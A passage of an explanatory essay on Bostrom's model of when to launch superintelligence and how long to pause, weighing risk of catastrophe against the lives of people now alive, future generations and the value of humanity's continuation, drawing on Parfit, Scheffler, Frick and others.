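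He expects safety research to speed up at the start of Phase 2, because researchers could study the actual system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and could use its abilities to help. In his examples, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 16 months of the pause therefore cut the risk nearly in half, and later months reduce it by much less.

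Counting the lives of everyone now alive favours short pauses. If AGI were ready now with a catastrophe risk of 20%, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If AGI were five years away and research removed 10% of the risk in each of those years, the best pause would be less than four months. Pauses of several years are best only when the risk is high.

The same assumptions can favour reaching AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and research before then removes only 5% of the risk a year. If developers could choose the length of both phases, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come 3.7 years earlier than with no acceleration and no pause. If the risk were 80%, the best choice would be to use all five years and then pause for another 2.2. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth",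 meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before deploying it.

The advice to hurry assumes a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed, and a smaller burst would weaken the reason for reaching AGI early. The model also leaves out the possibility that hurrying makes the finished system more dangerous, for example because developers skip checks. It uses the constant death rate of 2.5%, so its pauses are probably too short.

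Competition might also leave developers who hurry to AGI unable to pause for long enough once they get there. Bostrom thinks it would be relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause by using some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead at present is only a few months, while many of the pauses he finds best last 1.3 years. A longer pause would need cooperation between rivals or action by governments. He suggests that the US and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

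He also lists more than a dozen ways pauses, or campaigns for them, could do harm. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to accept another when it was needed. It might push AI work into military programmes or into less cooperative countries. Enforcing it might require a system of control that outlasted its purpose. If computer hardware kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Because of these dangers, a pause that looks best in the model could turn out badly in practice, though they do not show that pausing would be worse than not pausing.

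Safety tests could reduce the need to set a launch date in advance. In another version of the model, developers do not know the catastrophe risk and test the system repeatedly as they make it safer. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even tests this crude improve the expected result. In one of Bostrom's examples, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk slightly. The tests help only if developers are willing to delay when a system fails.

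DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, and so reflects the interests of someone over sixty with cancer better than those of people in general. Bostrom separately tests a case in which death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI is ready. If that happened now, with a catastrophe risk of 50%, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate. But his main results give these medical gains no weight. Even a moderate chance of such progress in the next few decades would be a reason to wait longer than those results suggest.

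### Paying for safety

People who count only existing lives also have a strong reason to spend money on making AI safer. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point saves 80 million of those lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people who die of all ordinary causes in a year.

The timing model supports the same conclusion. In the example with a 20% risk and safety progress of 10% a year, choosing the best launch date instead of launching now added about ten months to average life expectancy. Doubling safety progress to 20% a year would add about 48 years. It would also move the best date from eight months away to a little over three years away, because each year of waiting would reduce the risk more.

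Governments already put a money value on reducing the risk of death, and US agencies typically value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million. Lowering everyone's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore be worth about $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States, or about a tenth of the country's yearly output. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this kind of cost-benefit reasoning to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing disasters, even without giving special weight to distant generations. Gregory Lewis (2018) had made a related case for reducing extinction risk for the sake of people already alive, and the economist Charles Jones (2025) applied similar reasoning to spending on AI safety. The US calculation estimates the value of a given reduction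 in risk, but not how large a reduction a given budget could buy, which is much harder to estimate.

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones studied how much danger faster economic growth could justify. According to Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, a higher income is poor compensation for a risk of death, and the planner should stop the AI sooner. The tolerable risk is much larger if the AI also lowers death rates, because people then stand to gain years of life as well as income.

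## The case from the people who would live later

Bostrom's timing model counts only what happens to people who are already alive. A failed launch would also prevent all future people from being born, and some people think this loss is far greater than eight billion deaths. They would accept a much longer delay to make a launch slightly safer.

### Parfit's two wars

The best-known argument for this view is Parfit's comparison, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the war that kills everyone would kill only about 80 million more people than the other war, so nearly all of the extra loss is the future those people could have started.

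The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole span were a day, civilization so far would take up less than a second. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 130 million billion people would be born over a billion years. Nobody knows whether humanity could last that long, but even a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth 130 billion lives in expectation, which is far more than 80 million.

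Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would regret the happiness that later people never had. Others would regret the lost science, art and moral progress, which give them a reason to value humanity apart from anyone's welfare. He thought most people would disagree with both groups and see a bigger difference between peace and the first war. Researchers have since tested this guess in surveys.

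The argument grew out of the fear of nuclear war. During the Cold War, people asked whether it was better to be "red than dead", meaning to live under communism than to die resisting it. The philosopher McMahan (1986) objected that this question was too narrow, perhaps mainly because it ignored how a nuclear war would affect future generations. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later defended a more general claim, strong longtermism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) defines one version of it as the thesis that effects on the far future matter most in determining how good our options are.

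### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied this reasoning to the speed of technology. He began with a case for hurrying, because stars are already burning energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Delaying settlement by a century would therefore lose about that many possible lives, or more than ten trillion for each second of delay. If the inhabitants were simulated minds on star-powered computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

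On these figures, almost nothing else a person could do would achieve as much as bringing the settlement of space forward by one second. But Bostrom advised anyone who wants to maximize total welfare to concentrate on reducing existential risk, because humanity might never settle space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If the future lasted a billion years and were equally good throughout, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value. An extra percentage point of existential risk would lose the same amount in expectation. Bostrom therefore judged that a one-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

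In this last step, the exchange rate between extinction risk and delay depends only on how long the future lasts, because a larger population increases the losses from both in the same proportion. Even if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted just a million years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

Discounting makes much more difference. Bostrom thought his conclusion would hold even if future benefits were discounted somewhat, but the 3% a year he used in 2026 would overturn it. At that rate, an endless future is worth only as much as about 33 undiscounted years, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about four months. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because they see no reason why people's happiness should matter less if they live later.

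The exchange rate also leaves out the other ways humanity could end during the delay. The one-year rule from the self-interested calculation can include them if d stands for background extinction risk instead of one person's chance of dying, and if a successful launch would remove that risk. With a catastrophe risk of 20% and a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, waiting a year improves humanity's prospects if it lowers the catastrophe risk by at least 0.08 percentage points, the same reduction the healthy 30-year-old needed. However, her chance of dying rises as she ages, while the background extinction risk need not rise over time, so someone who wants to protect later generations has reason to wait longer than she does.

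A high background extinction risk would weaken this case for patience. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports an argument from Kenzi Amodei that the risk may be higher than it looks. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so some step between a lifeless star and such a civilization must be extremely hard. If that step is ahead of us, something will probably stop us too. A hostile superintelligence is an unlikely candidate, because one that spread through space would be as visible as a spreading civilization. The argument is too uncertain to put a number on the risk, since the hard step may be the origin of life, which is already behind us. But if the argument is right, a long wait for safer AI would leave humanity exposed to the other dangers that stop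 civilizations.

### The split before 2026

*Astronomical Waste* already contained the conflict that Bostrom modelled 23 years later. In one section, he asked what a utilitarian should do if she cares about particular people and doesn't count it as a loss if others never exist. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, existing people would each lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom compared a disaster of that size with poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that preventing it would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else.

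The answer changes if some existing people might live that long. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. He was less sure how much people would gain from vast resources, since Bill Gates does not seem much happier than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and much longer lives, which could keep adding to people's welfare. Existing people would then need humanity both to avoid catastrophe and to progress quickly enough to save them from old age. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare should choose safety over speed whenever they conflict, but someone who counts only particular people has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people will die of old age first.

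In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged faster progress in computer hardware to be probably bad from an impersonal perspective, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding. From a person-affecting perspective, he saw a case for speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century. *Superintelligence 27* qualifies this by arguing that once particular technologies offer even a modest chance of greatly extended life, existing people have much more to lose in a catastrophe and should be more careful about trading safety for speed.

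### Whether progress also brings the end closer

Even someone who cares about all future people might hope to help them by speeding up progress in general, so that every later generation is better off. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) imagines science, technology and values all suddenly jumping a year ahead, and shows that the result depends on whether the jump also brings forward the end of humanity.

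His method, set out more fully in Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, is to draw the value of human life at each moment as a curve and measure the area under it. Suppose a year of human history is worth 1 today and will be worth 10 by the time humanity ends. If the end date stays fixed, jumping ahead a year removes a year worth 1 and adds one worth 10. If the end also comes a year sooner, the jump removes the year worth 1 and adds nothing.

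Faster progress would bring forward a catastrophe caused by new technology, such as a failed launch of superintelligence, but it would not change the date of an asteroid strike. Ord thinks our ignorance of how progress affects extinction undermines the general case for speeding progress up. He suggests learning more about the connection, or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. For AI, the second option could mean speeding up safety research without speeding up the systems it is meant to make safe.

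People who discount the future can still prefer faster progress. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* quotes Ord's reply that theirs is an argument from impatience, because it favours reaching good things sooner even if people end up with less.

### The 97% comparison

In Bostrom's simplest 2026 model, a 97% chance that everyone dies gets the same score as the certain death of 97% of people. This is deliberate, since Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the catastrophe risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies.

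The LessWrong reader who used this comparison against the paper argued that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is the worse of the two. If 97% of people died, the remaining 240 million, roughly as many as were alive two thousand years ago, could have children and rebuild. If humanity took the gamble, there would be a 97% chance that nobody was left to do so. Almost everyone would be appalled by a plan to kill 97% of people for the benefit of the rest, so the reader concluded that they should reject the gamble too.

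The reader also tried to remove other reasons for preferring the gamble. A lottery could choose the survivors, so that everyone had the same odds, and it could choose whole groups of families and friends, so that fewer survivors would be bereaved. The argument also applies to the more complex models, with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. Launching then gets the same score as the certain death of about 2.6 billion people.

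Bostrom replies that killing may differ morally from letting technology advance. This is a fair criticism of the step from the plan to the gamble, since people may be appalled by the plan mainly because somebody carries out the killing. But a case without killers gives the same ranking. Suppose a doctor can stop only one of two natural plagues. The first will certainly kill 97% of people and leave the rest with very long lives. The second has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of leaving everyone with a very long life. A doctor who cares about later generations still has a powerful reason to stop the second plague, because it might leave nobody alive.

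His other reply, about unequal outcomes, also has some force, since everyone does end up with the same outcome under the gamble. But it is hard to believe that avoiding inequality is worth a 97% chance of losing every later generation, unless later generations count for almost nothing.

Neither reply, then, overturns the reader's ranking. For anyone who gives later people real weight, a risk of losing everyone at once is worse than the same expected number of deaths with survivors. It does not follow that every risky launch is as wrong as mass murder. Patients reasonably accept a 5% chance of dying in an operation that could give them many more years, and a population might knowingly accept similar odds, although nobody has asked it to. The argument also does not refute someone who gives later people no weight, since she can consistently say that the two options are equally good for existing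 people.

### Whether earlier generations would have gambled

Bostrom's reasoning would not have justified earlier generations in accepting near-certain death, because no elixir of life ever had the required 3% chance of success. But a smaller danger requires a smaller chance, so the objection about earlier generations is stronger than it first appears.

Take a generation with 40 years left that can try something with a chance s of giving everyone 1,400 years, a chance e of killing everyone, and no effect otherwise. Success adds 1,360 years per person and disaster removes 40. The attempt raises life expectancy when

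1,360 × s > 40 × e,

which means when e is less than 34 times s. A one-in-a-thousand chance of success would justify almost a 3.4% risk of extinction. If up to twenty generations took that gamble one after another, stopping only if it succeeded, there would be about a 50% chance that humanity had ended and a 1.5% chance that anyone had gained the longer life. Each generation would have improved its own members' prospects.

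Earlier generations did not actually face this gamble, because they had neither a treatment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending ageing nor a way of killing everyone. Superintelligence may offer much better odds, and if the launch succeeded, people would not need to gamble on long life again. Bostrom's model could therefore still give the right answer about AI despite the objection. But the objection does show that the reasoning would be disastrous as a standing rule, because it sets no limit on the total risk that successive generations could take.

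A defender of the person-affecting view can also accept the imagined history. If our ancestors had gambled and lost, we would never have existed, and our never existing would not have been a misfortune for anyone. Whether this answer is adequate depends on whether creating happy people is good in itself.

### Making people happy or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the late 1960s and early 1970s that morality gives us reasons to make existing people happy but no reason to create more happy people. Others can make an existing person worse off, but someone who never exists has no life that could go worse, so nobody wrongs her by failing to create her. Most people likewise think that a couple who decide against having children do not wrong the happy child they might have had.

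One LessWrong reader compared making AI policy on this basis to a sociopath's outlook. Another replied that many people who devote their lives to helping others hold some person-affecting view, because they do not find it obvious that creating happy people is altruistic while others are suffering. The second reader is right that the view is not selfish, since it can require a rich person to give up a great deal for strangers, though only for strangers who exist.

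Another reader objected that the impersonal view makes living people almost worthless by comparison. If 10²³ later lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in ten trillion is worth more than saving all eight billion people now alive. A supporter can answer that she values living people as much as anyone does, and that future people are simply far more numerous. But that does not help living people if policy is chosen by adding up all the lives at stake.

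Parfit distinguished the personal value of a life, which is how good it is for the person who lives it, from its moral value, which is how much better it makes the world. A happy life has personal value but may not have moral value. Both sides can agree that a child born in the year 3000 would be glad to be alive, but they disagree about whether the world would be worse without her.

Narveson's answer is harder to defend when applied to lives that go badly. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer from birth to death. If the happiness of a future life is no reason to create it, a defender of Narveson has to explain why misery is a reason not to. Without an explanation, the defender cannot object to an AI launch that would leave future generations in permanent misery.

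A more general difficulty is the non-identity problem, which arises because large choices affect who is born. In *The Further Future*, Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for two centuries, and the riskier one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time. The community chooses the riskier policy, which then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands of people. Under the safer policy, different couples would have met and had different children, so the victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living despite the catastrophe, the choice was not worse for them or for anyone else, yet it seems plainly wrong. Parfit found this so troubling that he thought people who decide on nuclear energy should, if possible, not hear of the problem.

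The timing of superintelligence would affect who is born at least as much. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore no objection to a launch that gives everyone now alive a long and comfortable life and then ruins the world for people born after 2150. Bostrom accepted in a note to *Astronomical Waste* that, on such a view, effects on people who do not yet exist give no general moral reason to act.

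A count of people alive today leaves out some near-term deaths. If a launch in 20 years killed everyone, the dead would include more than two billion people who have not yet been born. Parfit wrote that a man who leaves a trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, even though the child did not exist when he left it. Many people who feel no duty to create children would agree, and would want the count to include everyone alive at the launch.

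Parfit responds to the energy case with his No-Difference view. In a recorded talk, he said that lowering future people's quality of life, or killing many of them, is no less bad when it is worse for no particular person. He had hoped everyone would accept this, but not everyone has. The view also does not show that extinction is bad. The energy case compares two futures that both contain people, and someone can care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, without minding if there are none.

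The impersonal view has an equally serious problem, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, explains that it follows from adding up whatever makes life worth living. Ten billion people with excellent lives would be a worse outcome than a vastly larger number whose lives were barely worth living. Someone who wanted the greatest total would have to prefer a supercluster full of such lives to a smaller civilization in which everyone flourished.

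Parfit tried to avoid this conclusion by limiting how much value extra people can add during any one period. He could not accept a similar limit for suffering, because one more person in agony is always just as bad, however many others there are. Together, these views lead to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. Suppose there are an enormous number of people, and one in every ten billion has a wretched life while the rest have wonderful ones. If they all live in the same century, the good reaches its limit while the suffering keeps adding up, and the outcome is very bad. If the same people live ten billion at a time over many centuries, the outcome is very good. Parfit could not believe that changing only the dates of these lives could make this difference, and he ended the book without a theory that avoided both conclusions and solved the non-identity problem.

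These puzzles cast more doubt on filling the universe with people than on keeping humanity going. If each extra person alive in the same period adds less value than the last, spreading across ten trillion stars may add little, but another century with ten billion good lives is worth as much as the one before. The patience that *Astronomical Waste* recommends depends on the length of the future, not its population. Someone who rejects the calculations about the supercluster can still accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, provided she thinks it good for later generations to exist.

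## The case that humanity's continuation matters in itself

Many people who feel no duty to fill the universe with happy lives would still think it terrible if humanity ended. In the discussion of the timing paper, a reader told Bostrom that nearly any elected politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for living citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and that public debt may leave later generations worse off overall. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

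Several philosophers share this reader's view. They have tried to explain what would be so bad about the end of humanity without adding up the happiness of people who might have lived.

### Extinction without early deaths

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war, the American writer Jonathan Schell distinguished the end of humanity from the deaths of individual people. He compared two disasters. In the first, a war kills billions but leaves enough survivors for the species to recover. In the second, a substance makes everyone sterile but does no other harm. The war causes far more early deaths, but only the sterility ends humanity. Schell called extinction a second death. When a person dies, others remember her, use what she made and carry on what she started. Extinction also destroys this shared world, which normally outlives each of its members.

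In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) examined the same loss through two imagined scenarios. The lectures became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death.

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, a person will live a normal lifespan but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. Scheffler predicts that most people would be deeply dismayed, even though they would never experience the collision, and that many would lose interest in much of what they do. He also predicts that they would not weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and injustice to decide whether the destruction was good on balance. Cancer researchers already accept that a cure may come only after they die, but they would have much less reason to carry on if nobody would be left to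 benefit. The same is true of people who build institutions, write for later readers, keep up a tradition or raise children.

Part of the dismay would be grief for friends and family, who would die in the collision. The infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), removes this source of dismay. In the novel, no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, yet people sink into apathy and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler's argument does not depend on these details. He assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture.

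Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and no government treats this as an emergency. In the infertile world, people would die at the same ages, and the only difference would be that no one would be born after them. If the conjecture is right, people would regard that difference as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the existence of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

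He grants that most people work harder to stay alive than to protect humanity. His main claim is that their ability to find life worthwhile depends more on whether later generations will exist than on their own survival.

Scheffler also thinks people would sometimes put humanity's survival first. Suppose someone can either die sooner, with humanity continuing long afterwards, or live longer as the last person on Earth. Scheffler would choose to die sooner without hesitation, but fear of loneliness could explain that. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a version without the loneliness, in which the person who chooses the longer life reaches old age and humanity ends only when she dies. Anyone who would still choose to die sooner must care about what happens after her death. People who support a slower AI programme may be making a similar choice, accepting death at an ordinary age so that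 humanity is more likely to continue.

### How much depends on later generations

The afterlife conjecture is a prediction about a situation nobody has faced. People in an infertile world would have selfish reasons for alarm, because nobody would be there to look after the youngest when they grew old. Scheffler replies that the situation would be unacceptable even with robot carers. People's alarm might also be a reaction to shock, and a generation that had always known it would be the last might cope better. Scheffler thinks such a generation would more likely lack confidence from the start. Both replies are plausible, but they rest on his judgement rather than evidence.

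People would still want relief from severe pain, and Scheffler expects friendship to remain important. He is less sure about scholarship, music and good food, because their place in a good life may depend on a wider human history.

A harder question is why people aren't already depressed by the prospect of extinction, since humanity will end some day. Scheffler discusses a scene from Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* in which a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler suspects that people cannot connect such long periods with their ordinary decisions.

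The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed *Death and the Afterlife* for Boston Review, compared the dependence on later generations to a Ponzi scheme. If our lives get their value from the next generation's, and theirs from the generation after that, all of that value seems to be lost once there is a last generation.

The chain collapses only if all the value comes from later generations. Suppose half the value of a generation's lives doesn't depend on later generations, while the other half depends on how valuable the next generation's lives are. If lives score 100 when humanity has an endless future, the last generation scores 50, the one before it 75 and the one before that 87.5. Four generations before the end, the score is about 97. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how extinction in thirty years could badly damage people's lives today, while extinction in a million years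 would make no noticeable difference to them.

The conjecture applies less directly to a failed launch of superintelligence, because if the system killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to lose heart. The sense of pointlessness could come earlier, though, if people spent years expecting a launch that would probably kill them. The evidence that people want there to be later generations still applies to a sudden extinction, and they can object in advance to a launch that might prevent those generations from existing.

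In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argued that people have reasons to care about future generations even apart from a duty to do good. People love humanity, want the things they value to last, and have an interest in humanity's future because their own projects get much of their point from the generations that will follow. Those generations in turn depend on us to leave them a habitable world.

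### Keeping what is valuable

Wanting valued things to last is different from wanting as much value as possible, a distinction the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended in a late essay on conservatism. Someone who values a particular old building has a reason not to replace it with a slightly better one, because she values the building itself and not just its architectural merit. Cohen did not think existing things should always be kept, and he did not want to conserve injustice. A much better replacement might justify a loss that a slightly better one would not.

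Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* cites Cohen and the philosopher Johann Frick in connection with the view that humanity itself deserves this kind of protection. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that more happy people would live. The other is that humanity has final value, and the right response to something with final value is to sustain it.

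The second reason need not favour a larger population. Someone who thinks tigers are valuable in themselves will want to save them from extinction, but need not want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that a trillion people would be better than ten billion, so the second reason avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

It also leaves room for the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy", because it can swallow up real harms. Compare three outcomes, with numbers for how well each person's life goes:

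- Ann has 6, and Ben never exists.
- Ann has 6, and Ben has 1.
- Ann has 4, and Ben has 4.

If adding Ben is neutral, giving him a life at 1 doesn't make the world worse than it would be with Ann alone. The outcome in which both have 4 is better than that one, because it has more welfare and shares it equally, so it can't be worse than Ann alone either. But Ann is worse off in it than she would be alone, and the only thing that could make up for her loss is Ben's birth, which was supposed to add no value.

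A defender of neutrality can answer by considering who has a complaint. If Ann could have had 6, she can object to getting 4, but nobody can object if Ben is never born. This answer protects Ann, but it means giving up a single ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The dispute matters for AI because launching it or delaying it changes who is born. If births could cancel out harms, a planner could excuse large losses to living people by pointing to children born later.

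Owen Clifton, whose paper on extinction Queen's University announced, points out that losing a utopian future seems terrible while losing a dystopian one does not, even if the dystopia contains more total happiness. He presents this as an objection to utilitarianism, but it is also a problem for the view that humanity has final value, meaning that its existence is valuable in itself, since humanity would survive in the dystopia too. The best answer is that final value gives a strong reason to keep humanity going, but enough misery can outweigh it. Someone who accepts this answer should not count every future with humans in it as a success.

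### Whether the loss is only to living people

James Lenman challenged this idea in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002). According to Scheffler's summary, Lenman argues that because humans will die out some day, it makes no difference from an impersonal perspective whether this happens sooner or later. Whenever the end comes, some generation will be the last and will leave its work unfinished, so a delay only moves those misfortunes to other people.

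Lenman's argument is a particular problem for anyone who accepts the comparison with tigers. If more tigers at one time are no better than fewer, it is unclear why more centuries of tigers would be better. Humanity has already existed for about 300,000 years, so if its existence is valuable, the world already has that value.

One reply uses Cohen's distinction. A curator protects a painting this year because it is valuable and in danger, not because she wants to produce as many painting-years as possible. Next year's curator will have the same reason to protect it. Neither is entitled to burn the painting just because it will certainly crumble eventually.

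Lenman accepts that people have good reasons, centred on their own generation, to prefer that extinction come later, though other considerations can override them. He and those who think humanity has final value can therefore both oppose a reckless launch. But if people stopped caring about humanity's survival, reasons based on a generation's own attachments might disappear. If humanity has final value, people would still have a reason to protect it.

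Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a more limited conclusion using contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject because of how the act affects people. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because neither people who never exist nor civilization itself can have grounds for rejecting a principle.

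Her account explains why a launch that kills everyone would be wrong, since eight billion people would have the strongest possible complaint. It also explains why nobody would do wrong if every couple in the world freely decided not to have children and felt no distress about it. Many people will accept this and still think that humanity's end would be a great loss.

Scheffler's conjecture helps a contractualist explain this feeling, because the trauma could be enormous if the approach of extinction made people's lives seem pointless. But another of his examples suggests that trauma is not the whole explanation. In it, a powerful being can restore people's sense of purpose in the infertile world either by making humanity fertile again or by giving everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe there will be later generations. The drug would remove the distress, but hardly anyone would think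 it as good as restored fertility. People want others to exist after them, and just believing that they will is not enough. Scheffler admits that this shows what people think is valuable, and that they could be mistaken.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue against the view, shared by Finneron-Burns and Frick, that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. If they are right, the births that extinction would prevent do count. Frick still has a reason to prevent extinction even if they are wrong, because he relies on the value of humanity and not on claims by possible people.

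### Ten ageless people

New generations could stop arriving even if humanity did not go extinct. One reader of the timing paper imagined two societies of ten happy people, one where the same ten people never age and another where people are born, grow old and die but the number stays at ten. The reader wondered whether counting only existing people would make the ageless society many orders of magnitude better.

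On Bostrom's figures, people in the ageless society can each expect 1,400 years and those alive at the start of the other society can expect 40, so the ageless society is 35 times better for its first members. The gap would reach many orders of magnitude only if people lived for millions of years.

Over 1,400 years, however, each society contains the same 14,000 years of happy life. If people in the mortal society live to 80, about 175 people share those years instead of ten. Judged by total happiness, the two societies are equally good. The factor of 35 measures how much better one society is only if people born later count for nothing.

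The species also continues in both societies, provided that the ageless people replace anyone who dies in an accident. The mortal society has a birth about every eight years, whereas the ageless society would need one only about every 140 years and so would have no children for most of its history.

The choice between the two depends on what people value besides welfare and the species. Singer's point that people who never exist cannot know what they are missing favours the ageless society. Cohen's outlook also favours it if the particular things worth keeping are these ten people, with their friendships and memories. But someone who wants to preserve childhood, parenthood and the handing down of traditions would choose the mortal society. She might also worry that the same ten people would keep the same opinions and leaders for centuries.

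The case also shows a limit of the infertility scenario. Many projects that seem pointless without later generations need only a long future with people in it. If nobody aged, medical researchers could finish their own work and novelists would keep their readers.

Scheffler would resist this conclusion. In a third lecture added to *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that a life without death would lose the stages, dangers and scarcity of time that shape human values. In his view, people need others to live on after them, but they also need to die themselves. This argument has more force against true immortality than against the life Bostrom describes, in which people stop ageing but can still die. They would still face danger and grief and have to choose how to use limited time, though they would have far more of it.

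A successful launch could move the real world towards the ageless society. If eight billion people had the death rate Bostrom assumes and the population stayed constant, there would be fewer than six million births a year, compared with about 130 million now. Someone who values the arrival of new generations would see this as a loss, though a much smaller one than extinction.

### How much risk longer lives could justify

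Anyone who values both long life and humanity's continuation has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Let w be the number of years of her own life that a person would consider equal in value to humanity continuing. On Bostrom's figures, and leaving out background extinction risk, she should prefer launching now to never launching when the catastrophe risk x satisfies

(1 − x)(1,400 + w) > 40 + w,

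which means when x is below 1,360/(1,400 + w).

One way to estimate w is to ask for the smallest reduction in the chance of extinction that she would die for. If she would give up her remaining 40 years to lower it by one percentage point, but not by less, then w is 4,000.

| Smallest reduction in the chance of extinction she would give up 40 years for | Value of w in years | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
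|---|---|---|
| None would be enough | 0 | 97% |
| 100 percentage points | 40 | 94% |
| 10 percentage points | 400 | 76% |
| 1 percentage point | 4,000 | 25% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 40,000 | 3.3% |

The second row describes someone who would be barely willing to die today to save humanity from certain extinction. She would still accept a launch with a 94% chance of killing everyone, because it offers her much more than the 40 years she was ready to give up. The choices that Scheffler and Kolodny describe involve lives of ordinary length, so they show only that w is at least a few decades. Someone who makes the unselfish choice in those cases may care far more about humanity than that, but we would have to ask about a harder choice to find out.

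Even a moderate value of w makes people more willing to wait. If the 80-year-old in the earlier example values humanity's continuation as much as 4,000 years of his own life, a one-year wait is worthwhile for him once it lowers a 20% risk by about 1.1 percentage points, rather than the earlier 4.2. A fall from 20% to 18%, which was too small before, is now enough.

For Lenman, w would depend on how attached living people are to humanity's future. Someone who follows Finneron-Burns would instead compare individual complaints, and on the earlier figures, length of life does not settle which is strongest. If the risk falls from 20% to 18% during a year's delay, the 80-year-old loses about 28 years of life expectancy by waiting, and the 30-year-old gains about 28. The 30-year-old can add that a launch would expose her to a deadly risk she never accepted, while the 80-year-old can say that a delay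 leaves him to die of a disease the launch might have cured.

Even if humanity's continuation matters in itself, that doesn't determine how to weigh it against other goods. But people who look after irreplaceable things do take some risks with them. Museums lend paintings abroad so that more people can see them, even though a plane carrying them could crash. No museum would lend a masterpiece if it had a 20% chance of losing it. If humanity deserves at least as much care, a small risk might be acceptable to lengthen billions of lives, but not the risks of 50% or more that the simplest life-expectancy calculation allows.

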